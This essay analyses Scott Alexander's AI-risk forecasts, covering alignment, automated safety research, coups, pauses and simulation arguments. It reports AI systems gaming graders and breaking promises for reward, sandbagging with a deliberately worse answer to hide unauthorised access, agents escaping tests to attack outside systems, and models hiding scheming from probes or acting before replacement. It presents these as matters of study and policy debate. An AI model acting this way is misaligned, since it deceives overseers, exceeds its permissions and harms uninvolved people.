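Once AI passes the point of no return, humanity's survival depends on that AI's goals. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to reach that point will have the goal of eliminating the human population, given the effort companies now put into safety. He would raise this to 50% if companies did only what normal corporate incentives encourage. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential.

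### Adding up the estimates

Alexander's estimates imply that, with present effort, there is a 20% chance of a hostile AI that nobody can stop. If that doesn't happen, there is a 30% chance that humanity loses its potential in some other way, which is 24% of the total. A partly misaligned AI might limit what people can do, a regime with abhorrent values might control the AI, or a nuclear war or engineered plague might come first. That leaves a 56% chance of avoiding all of these outcomes. The table also shows the calculation for ordinary incentives, assuming that the 30% doesn't change.

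| Outcome | Ordinary incentives | Present effort |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 50% | 20% |
| They don't, but something else permanently curtails human potential | 15% | 24% |
| Neither | 35% | 56% |

Alexander's p(doom) of 20% matches only the first row. Philosophers usually count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, and by that definition, his figures add up to 44%. He doesn't explain the difference, but he probably uses "doom" in the everyday sense of everyone dying. He also admits that he may be too attached to 20%, partly because it "doesn't sound too high or too low".

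Alexander gives a 40% chance that the year 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, compared with 56% from the table. The table has no deadline, which probably explains most of the difference. If hazard rates stay constant between and beyond his figures, and the date of AGI doesn't affect the length of the gap that follows it, there is about a 22% chance that AI still hasn't passed the point of no return by 2100. Excluding those futures lowers the 56% to about 44%. The possibility of a lasting underclass could easily account for the remaining four points or so.

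Only half of these utopias would also appeal to people today. In the other half, Alexander imagines a very effective version of bread and circuses that makes people happy while sacrificing important parts of human life. His examples include super-addictive drugs and "Ultra-TikTok". Banning such things too eagerly could also backfire, because the same rules might forbid immortality or enhanced intelligence. He hopes that AI forecasters will show people where they are heading and that some kind of willpower enhancement will help them resist, but he wonders how many would want it.

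### What would the AIs want?

Alexander argues that training will probably give an AI values unlike ours, because value systems similar to ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. People would then want the future to follow human values while the AI wanted it to follow its own, so the AI would have a reason to remove or disempower them even if it bore them no ill will. He adds that many AIs already cheat on their tasks, so the trouble may start early.

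A tiny fraction of the possible outcomes can still be the most likely result. Most strings of letters are gibberish, yet a model trained on human writing nearly always produces words. Alexander makes a similar point about values. Language models already seem to know the full complexity of what humans care about, which people once worried nobody could teach an AI. He also finds the models "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting".

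An AI can know what people value without caring about it. Alexander thinks reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) could get AIs to act on that knowledge. In a typical version, a model answers the same question in two ways, and another AI picks the answer that better follows a written list of principles. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. Pessimists reply that this training covers only a small fraction of possible situations, and that nobody knows how the model will behave in the rest.

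Alexander answers with research on *emergent misalignment*. When researchers train a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing code with hidden security holes, it can become malicious in unrelated conversations. He infers that "good" and "evil" by human standards are such prominent directions inside these models that training one behavior along them shifts the others too. By the same reasoning, a little good training might make a model good in general.

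This is a reasonable inference, but the same effect could work against him. Alexander expects the first AIs past the point of no return to have had two kinds of training. RLAIF pushes them towards good behaviour, while agency training makes them ambitious and gives them goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. He hopes that RLAIF has the stronger effect, or that the result resembles a workaholic who still wouldn't commit murder for an extra dollar. But if agency training accidentally rewards cheating, it could make the model more "evil" in general.

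Others are somewhat more confident in current training methods. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* discusses a blogger who sees about a 70% chance that reinforcement learning from human feedback will align the large majority of AIs capable of seizing power. One defence of that figure is that critics must show what is wrong with the methods companies use now, rather than with older ones. Recent work on reward-seeking comes close to showing a flaw in current methods.

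### Good values or good grades?

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. A model that shares its developers' aims and a model that only pursues a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

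The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run for capability, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used documents rather than instructions to convey the preferences because a capable model might have suspected a test if the preferences were in its instructions. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

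| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. It broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. The model sided with the grader more often as the training run went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. This difference makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

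The results count against Alexander's hopes for RLAIF, because RLAIF also uses a grader. An AI trained that way might learn to give answers the grader rewards without adopting the principles behind them. More varied training wouldn't necessarily help, and safety tests wouldn't necessarily catch the problem, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards would score as well as one with good values.

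An AI that seeks high scores is still far from one that seeks to eliminate humanity. It has every reason to behave while people control the grading, but they may not control it past the point of no return. Højmark and colleagues note that an AI that pleases its graders only to protect another goal would have no reason to continue once they lost power over it, and that one that values reward for its own sake might try to seize control of the grading. Good behaviour before the point of no return is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards than Alexander's remark about friendly models suggests.

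The experiment covers only coding tasks and a model without safety training, so it is better evidence about his 50% than about his 20%. The models have also looked less "non-plotting" since June. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. None of this shows a wish to harm humanity in general, but it makes a 50% chance of hostile AI under ordinary incentives look reasonable. To justify the 20%, he then needs a strong argument that safety work will remove most of that danger.

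### Could AI solve alignment in time?

Alexander's argument is that AI will do the safety work itself. He asks his readers to consider the least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem. With one assumption that he leaves unstated, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A million of the best human researchers could probably solve alignment if they had centuries to work on it.
2. An AI no smarter than those researchers would therefore be enough, because a company could run millions of copies for what would feel to them like centuries.
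3. Such an AI will exist before any AI that can take humanity past the point of no return.
4. The company will give it this work, and will get honest results or be able to recognise dishonest ones.

To lower the risk from 50% to 20%, safety work has to prevent a hostile AI in 60% of the futures that would otherwise end with one. If this argument had to account for the whole reduction, and its four steps were independent and equally likely, each step would need a probability of about 88%. Other safety work would lower that requirement, but Alexander offers this as his basic argument for the 20%.

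The first step is hard to assess unless alignment is an ordinary scientific problem, in which case it is hard to doubt. The second depends on how fast the AIs think as well as how many there are. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person needs ten years to do a century's worth of thinking, and ten years is Alexander's median for the whole gap between AGI and the point of no return. A million copies can divide up the work, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last. They would also compete for chips with the AIs making the next model more capable.

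His definitions support the third step. He thinks the point of no return probably requires at least superhuman AI that has spread widely, so AI as good as the top researchers should come first. The danger is that AI becomes good at alignment unusually late. AI companies train their models mostly on objective, profitable tasks with plenty of data, and the philosophical parts of alignment are very different. An AI might be able to run the economy, or destroy humanity, before it could do this work.

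Alexander replies that the companies are training their models hard in machine learning research, and that at least some of this skill should carry over to alignment research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also has fairly objective tests of success and doesn't require settling moral philosophy. But models seem to be behind on the harder parts of alignment research. It requires designing AI evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, and models did poorly at both in METR's November tests.

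The fourth step could fail if a misaligned AI *sandbagged*, pretending to work on alignment while deliberately failing. Alexander thinks this would be harder than it sounds, because a misaligned AI would try to make its successor share its strange goals, so it would need to solve alignment for itself while giving humans fake results. Lie detectors and detailed supervision might catch it. Humans could also turn AIs against one another by offering to preserve some copies of whichever one handed over the real research.

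This reply works best against an AI that needs the answer urgently. An AI that could wait might do no real research at all, which would leave less to find. A model has already hidden what it can do. Højmark and colleagues recount from Anthropic's documentation that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was covering up cheating rather than sabotaging safety research, but the skill is similar.

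A reward-seeking AI could spoil the research without plotting to. If human judges can't tell a sound solution from one that only looks sound, an AI that wants their approval will learn to produce whichever is easier. Pitting several such AIs against one another would help only if the judges could tell which was right. This seems a more serious objection than sandbagging because it requires only a tendency researchers have already measured.

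*Success without dignity*, an earlier attempt to describe how humanity might muddle through, begins with reaching powerful, roughly human-level AI that is already safe. Alexander's first stage doesn't require the AI to be aligned, because he thinks supervisors could get good work even from a misaligned one. That makes the stage easier to reach, but much more then depends on the supervision.

In the scenario he considers most likely, automated alignment researchers arrive in the early 2030s. They never fully understand how models work, but they develop good probes, detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Companies then train models against the probes, which sometimes makes the models honest and sometimes teaches them to hide their scheming from the probes. With the help of other methods and some luck, the probes end up catching the scheming, and humans come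 to trust the AIs with the rest of the alignment problem.

Early results from probes are promising. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. But a thought is harder to detect when training has taught the model to hide it.

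The argument also doesn't explain why the companies' effort matters so much. A company that cared only about profit would have the same automated researchers, so the fall from 50% to 20% must come partly from the companies' willingness to devote computing power to alignment and act on the results. But Alexander puts only 20 percentage points between a very good, well-funded alignment team and a mediocre, rushed one. If present effort lies between those two and gives a 20% risk, the mediocre team would leave the risk no higher than 40%. The risk would reach his 50% only if ordinary incentives produced something worse than a mediocre team. That is possible, but a company selling AI to hospitals and banks has commercial reasons to do better.

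### Would someone use AI to seize power?

An AI that obeys its makers perfectly would make them very powerful. Alexander accepts that as a company nears superintelligence, its leaders, the government or a faction within the government will be tempted to align it to themselves and become dictators. But when he tries to imagine a corporate coup in detail, he "can't make it hang together". The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from the security staff who should notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital chief persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because many people would have to agree and keep quiet.

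The comparison works for a company run by people, but automation weakens it. In Alexander's scenario, AIs do most of the alignment research by the 2030s. The more of the alignment and security teams they replace, the fewer people a chief executive would have to persuade. Doctors who refused to kill could also go to the police, but a whistleblower might get no outside help if the AI was already too powerful to stop. And a coup might not need secret changes, because a company could openly train its AI to follow the company's instructions, which sounds like a sensible safety measure, and misuse it later.

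Alexander finds a government coup scarier, though he can imagine the public in the United States having many chances to discover and prevent one. He doesn't discuss countries where the public would have fewer chances.

He also thinks that even a successful coup would usually turn out all right. A completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. Once humanity spread to other stars, most people would be out of the dictator's reach, because orders can't travel faster than light.

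But rulers have often been brutal out of conviction rather than sadism, and a secure dictator with strong religious or political beliefs could impose them for as long as technology kept the dictator alive. Moving far away may not help either, because the dictator could decide who was allowed to leave and put a loyal AI that needed no further orders on every ship. Even a kind dictator might forbid ways of living that others would have chosen, which could count as permanently curtailing human potential.

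The other dangers in the 30% are more familiar. Countries about to lose the AI race might launch nuclear weapons at the likely winner, and terrorists might use AI to design a plague. Alexander expects companies to train their own models heavily against helping with bioweapons. He also expects governments to ban openly downloadable models after the first disaster that frightens people enough, unless those models have already become too expensive to make.

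He doesn't say how he divides the 30% among these dangers. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. It puts the chance that people use AI to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future at about 8%. Alexander's corresponding figures are 20% and 24%, though his second figure is broader and has no time limit. In both sets of estimates, the other dangers are at least as likely as misalignment to cost humanity its future.

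### How does his 20% compare with other people's?

Estimates of p(doom) run from almost nothing to near certainty. Alexander collected several in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* in March 2023, and more in October 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* reports that the median for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was about 5% in the previous year's survey.

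| Who | What the figure covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, 2023 | Doom from AI | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extremely bad outcomes such as extinction | Median about 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median at least 10% |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | p(doom), which he doesn't define | 20% |
| People working on alignment, 2023 | Doom from AI | Average about 30% |
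| Paul Christiano | Doom shortly after AI reaches human level | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI kills everyone | About 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023 | Doom from AI | Over 90% |

The figures measure different things, and even one person's can vary widely. The 2023 list gives 10–20% for Christiano, well below his 50% for the period just after human-level AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting that governments assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat above 50%.

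Alexander gives about equal weight to the pessimism of most alignment specialists and to the optimism of ordinary AI experts, the public and common sense. His list puts the 2023 figure for machine learning researchers at 5–10%, and the midpoint between that and the 2023 figure for people working on alignment is about 19%. He also suspects that his optimism about safety techniques comes from not understanding them well enough to see their flaws, which is a reason to give his judgment less weight than the experts'.

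The weight that ordinary experts' views deserve depends partly on what they know. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. About 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Much of the case for danger rests on this prediction. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas.

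People may be unconcerned because they know little about the subject, but those who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship. Field's results are a reason to discount the sceptics somewhat but not to ignore them, because the most worried participants knew slightly less about the engineering.

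A much larger survey, by a team at University College London, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most and found that extinction wasn't their main concern (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). But a researcher could worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and still give extinction a 10% chance.

The strongest pessimists reject Alexander's middle position. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for MIRI, argue that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if it is built with anything like today's methods. Alexander accepts most of this picture, but he thinks training has an even chance of producing acceptable goals and that automated research can fix many of the cases where it doesn't.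 He can think of many ways for humanity to win, and all of them would have to fail for misalignment to end in catastrophe.

Having many safeguards helps less if they share a weakness. Probes, supervision and automated research all depend on people being able to tell whether an AI is honest, so they could all fail together if people can't.

Some prominent researchers have given new warnings since June. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Neither statement includes a probability to compare with Alexander's, but Pachocki,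 at least, knows much more than Alexander about the most advanced models.

The public may also be approaching his level of pessimism. He wrote in June that he was still more pessimistic than the average person. By September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). People might mean anything from 5% to 50% by "moderate", so he could still be right, but the difference between his view and the public's is probably smaller than he thought.

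### Is the singularity part of a simulation?

Alexander gives a 66% chance that the singularity is "intimately related" to the universe being a simulation. If it is, someone who knew what the simulators were thinking could predict some of the events he forecasts better than ordinary forecasters could.

Alexander starts from Nick Bostrom's argument that if each real civilisation simulates many others, a randomly chosen person probably lives in a simulation. He adds that civilisations would be especially interested in simulating the singularity, the "hinge of history". Simulated people would then be concentrated near that moment, while real people are spread across history, so finding yourself near it is evidence that you are simulated. Alexander thinks his average reader is closer to the singularity than 99.99% of people throughout history, and that he himself is closer than 99.999%.

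Simple arithmetic shows how this could lead to 66%. Roughly 100 billion real people have ever lived, and about ten million of them are as close to the singularity as his average reader. If simulators create 20 million more people in that position, two out of three people in it are simulated. A reader of the blog should then expect to be simulated, even if simulated people are a tiny minority of everyone who has ever existed.

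The chance also depends on the number of simulations, which nobody knows. With one million simulated people near the singularity instead of 20 million, it would be about 9%. Bostrom's original argument allows that very few civilisations survive long enough to run such simulations, or that very few choose to. People can't settle this from their place in history, because real people would live through the years before a singularity whether or not anyone ever simulated them.

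Alexander admits that the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for people far from the singularity, such as someone with no interest in AI in a country with no AI industry. This is a problem because an AI researcher and a farmer in the same world are either both in a simulation or both outside one, yet under the argument their positions count as opposite evidence. That difference makes sense only if simulators create full minds for people near the singularity and leave out most of the others, or replace them with something like extras in a film.

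A more ordinary explanation is that we only seem to live at the hinge of history, just as many generations have believed that they lived in the last days. Alexander can use his closeness to the singularity as evidence only to the extent that he is sure it is close, and he gives a 25% chance that even AGI won't arrive until after 2045, if ever. His own main objection is "Too weird."

Alexander suggests that a simulation might end after the singularity, because everyone would be dead or in utopia and nothing interesting would be left to watch. In the happiest scenario, the simulators have laws that protect simulated people and give them a utopia even if AI kills them. He still thinks humanity should fight for a good outcome, because the purpose of the simulation may be to see whether a species like ours would have survived.

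Alexander's 66% chance that we live in a simulation is hard to reconcile with his 40% chance of utopia by 2100. If the unsimulated third of his futures reach utopia by then about 44% of the time, they contribute only 15 of the 40 percentage points. The other 25 would have to come from simulations, so nearly two in five of those would have to keep running until 2100 with happy inhabitants. Yet he thinks a simulation would probably end once the singularity has passed. He seems to have made his other forecasts as if the world were not simulated.

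## Would a warning or a pause change the outcome?

Alexander gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster badly frightens people before the point of no return, and a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause by then. Either could improve the odds of making AI safe, but his p(doom) is 20% whether or not he allows for a pause.

### What counts as a warning shot?

In the Astral Codex Ten post, a warning shot has to be a specific event that frightens people as much as 9/11 or the start of COVID did. The definition doesn't depend on the number of deaths, so it could include a sufficiently frightening near miss but not a serious failure that people shrugged off.

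Alexander thinks such a disaster could come from an AI that is clever in most ways but still makes stupid mistakes. He says AI's intelligence is rising faster than its "floor for common sense", by which he means the stupidest mistake it ever makes. If an AI running part of a power grid wanted to do something terrible with it, a prudent one would wait until nobody could stop it. An AI with poor judgment might act too early to get away with it, but still competently enough to cause an obviously deliberate disaster.

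Even a rational AI might not wait for better odds. Most models should expect their makers to replace them before the point of no return, so a one in a thousand chance of success now is better for them than no chance after retirement. Alexander adds that human terrorists often carry out attacks that can't succeed.

However, people will probably be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, and might start with small subsystems and wait until the errors are gone. AI could then become superintelligent in a lab before it controlled anything important, and a superintelligence would know to wait. Companies and journalists could dismiss smaller failures, such as a crashed self-driving car, as ordinary bugs.

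### Did the 2026 incidents qualify?

A possible warning emerged within six weeks of the post. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days.

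More cases followed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

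Many people, including OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*), but it wasn't one by Alexander's definition. After 9/11, the United States grounded civil aircraft and was at war within a month. In March 2020, governments closed schools and told people to stay at home. Nothing similar happened in 2026. Alexander also expected the first warning shot to bring a ban on openly downloadable models, but Perrigo describes dozens of companies campaigning for such models within days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging the American government not to ban these models.

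Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks people panicked too much. On his account, OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. This is a fair criticism of some headlines, but poor restrictions explain only how the agents got out. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

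The incidents partly support both of Alexander's arguments. The agents acted rashly instead of waiting, as he would expect of a model that causes a warning shot. They also did little harm, partly because nobody had put them in charge of anything dangerous. But OpenAI didn't dismiss the attack as a bug, which makes one of his reasons for doubt look weaker.

Alexander doesn't mention that a near-disaster can't frighten people if the company keeps it secret from them. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes within OpenAI to May, about two months before the company told the public.

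Even so, by September most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. This is closer to what Alexander calls a "fuzzy generic warning shot", a growing sense that AI is getting too powerful too quickly. He excludes this from his 50%, which covers only specific events, but thinks it could lead to a pause.

### The pause he wants

Alexander's "pause" is a slowdown. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres for illegal training and let AI advance only at a slow, agreed rate. Alignment researchers would test each generation of AI before release, watch it afterwards and develop fixes that should still work in unfamiliar situations. He thinks this could buy 20 to 50 years, though nobody would have to use all of that time. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups outside both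 countries' control race ahead.

In July, he explained a detailed version in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on a new scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. He wrote some of the scenario but isn't a listed co-author. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their deal works in four steps:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
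2. They find the existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and customer records lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.
4. They set a ceiling on AI's capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the top human geniuses, and these AIs spend roughly ten years working on alignment inside guarded data centres.

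Neither country has to trust the other, but either could hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That depends on software improving slowly. If software efficiency kept growing fivefold a year, the present rate in METR's simpler model, then in under three years the hidden chips could do as much as all of that country's chips can do today. The secret project would probably improve its software more slowly, because it would have little compute for experiments.

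Treaties also break down. Alexander notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from a pause agreement within a decade or two. His 20 to 50 years is therefore better understood as the longest delay a pause could achieve than as a forecast of how long one would last.

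### Could the two governments agree?

Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a good pause if the United States decided today it wanted one. The pause would have to satisfy both countries and most of the AI safety community. China has reasons to agree, since its leaders have said they worry about AI and it would gain from almost any delay while it is behind. However, China experts in Washington consider it a bad negotiating partner, and Alexander expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. Leaders might also refuse to believe that monitoring of the pause works.

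He puts the chance of a pause at any time before the point of no return at 40%, even after allowing for the chance that the US government never wants one. Later talks must therefore be far more likely to succeed than talks today. If there were a 60% chance that the government eventually sought a pause, its efforts would need a two in three chance of success to reach 40%. Three independent attempts with a 15% chance each would also give almost 40%, but repeated talks would tend to fail for the same reasons.

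Alexander expects conditions to improve, because a warning shot might change minds or a Democratic president might be keener to negotiate. If a warning shot raised the chance of a pause to 65%, for instance, his figures would imply a 15% chance of a pause without a warning shot. He weighs this against the lobbying power of American technology companies and the risk of a weak compromise that is a pause only in name.

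Even a good agreement would have major drawbacks for the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty and acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The paper still favors the treaty over a race, but a president who doubted that superintelligence was near would see mostly the drawbacks.

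### Why doesn't a pause lower his 20%?

If a pause removed all the danger, a 40% chance of one would lower Alexander's p(doom) from 20% to 12%, because the risk would remain in only 60% of futures. He gives two reasons for not lowering it that far. First, pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer, because longer timelines and more warning shots help both diplomacy and alignment. Second, a pause might help alignment "a little" but would mostly delay the danger.

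The table shows how much difference each reason could make, starting from a 20% risk if pauses were impossible.

| Risk without a pause, in the futures that get one | Share of that risk the pause removes | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 12% |
| 10% | All | 16% |
| 20% | Half | 16% |
| 10% | Half | 18% |

Staying near 20% is therefore reasonable if both reasons are sound, but the first is doubtful. A warning shot is better news than a hostile AI that hides its intentions, but worse than an AI that never misbehaves. Governments may be most willing to pause in futures where AI is visibly dangerous, and there would then be more risk for a pause to remove.

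The second reason conflicts with his estimate that the risk differs by 20 percentage points between a very good, unhurried alignment team and a mediocre, rushed one. A pause would provide more time. If present effort is halfway between the two, the extra time and care could cut the risk by about ten points, or half.

His own guess that allowing for a pause lowers his p(doom) by a few points also implies a cut of about that size. If his p(doom) were 22% without a pause and 18% with a 40% chance of one, a pause would have to lower the risk by ten points on average, which is much more than a little, because the whole four-point difference would come from 40% of futures.

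Alexander says the delay could last "maybe centuries", but he expects a good pause to add only 20 to 50 years. He is right that a p(doom) with no deadline doesn't account for the value of delay. People alive today would still benefit greatly if a catastrophe came 30 years later.

### What else could go wrong during a pause?

Humanity could destroy itself in some other way while it waited for safer AI. Alexander gives what he calls "fake numbers" for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance of destruction by bioweapons, 5% by nuclear weapons and 5% by social decline. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

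A pause is worthwhile on these figures only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases other risks. The table assumes that the other risks are constant from year to year, and that without a pause AI would either kill everyone or end those risks.

| Length of pause | Chance of destruction by other means | The 20% risk from AI must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 19% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 18% |
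| 10 years | 5% | 16% |
| 20 years | 10% | 11% |
| 30 years | 14% | 7% |
| 50 years | 23% | No reduction is enough |

Alexander calls short pauses, such as five years, "no-brainers", and the table supports this. He also thinks a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm. For that to be true on survival alone, the pause would have to cut the risk from AI by about two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would help alignment only a little. He adds that a pause might make dictatorship less likely, which the table doesn't include.

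The table may make long pauses look worse than they are. Under Plan A, AIs as good as human geniuses would be available from the mid-2030s to work on other problems, and two countries that inspect each other's data centres might be less likely to go to war. But the same AIs could help someone make new weapons, so Plan A confines the fastest AI-driven growth to closely monitored zones.

Some people worry that progress would never restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to revive, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Making companies stop work completely would endanger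 investment, but Alexander's plan would endanger it much less because they would keep training and selling models.

### Activists and the fallback plan

Alexander supports pause activism "nervously but committedly". He fears that its strongest forms will create an us-against-them conflict or lead to a badly designed pause. Such a pause could let chips pile up and cause a sudden leap in AI when it ended, let countries that hadn't paused take the lead, or calm the public without slowing AI much. He also worries that activists will focus on attacking alignment researchers and the most careful companies.

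In the autumn, he developed this worry in a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies should stop and their employees should quit even if rivals carry on. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback called "Plan C". In this plan, the companies that care most about alignment keep their lead, pause together near the dangerous point, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. The plan would fail if the worried employees at those companies quit.

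Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to a crude race for dominance, because its supporters also assume they are the good guys who need to get there first. Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. That is a serious weakness, since they would have to give up the race just when winning it seemed most valuable.

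*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests a middle course in which one company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. This plan avoids much of Alexander's objection, because the company would keep its staff and could limit how much of its lead it lost.

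### What has changed since June?

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. But Alexander's pause can't work without such tools, so the letter matters more to his 40% than its cautious wording suggests.

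The US government had already shown that it could restrict access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that company leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did briefly stop some work alone. It announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These halts show that a leading company can stop and restart, but they are weak evidence that rivals would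 follow, because OpenAI was fixing its own containment problems, not inviting others to join it.

In September, Amodei went further. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the table above, a two-year delay would need to lower Alexander's 20% by only about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

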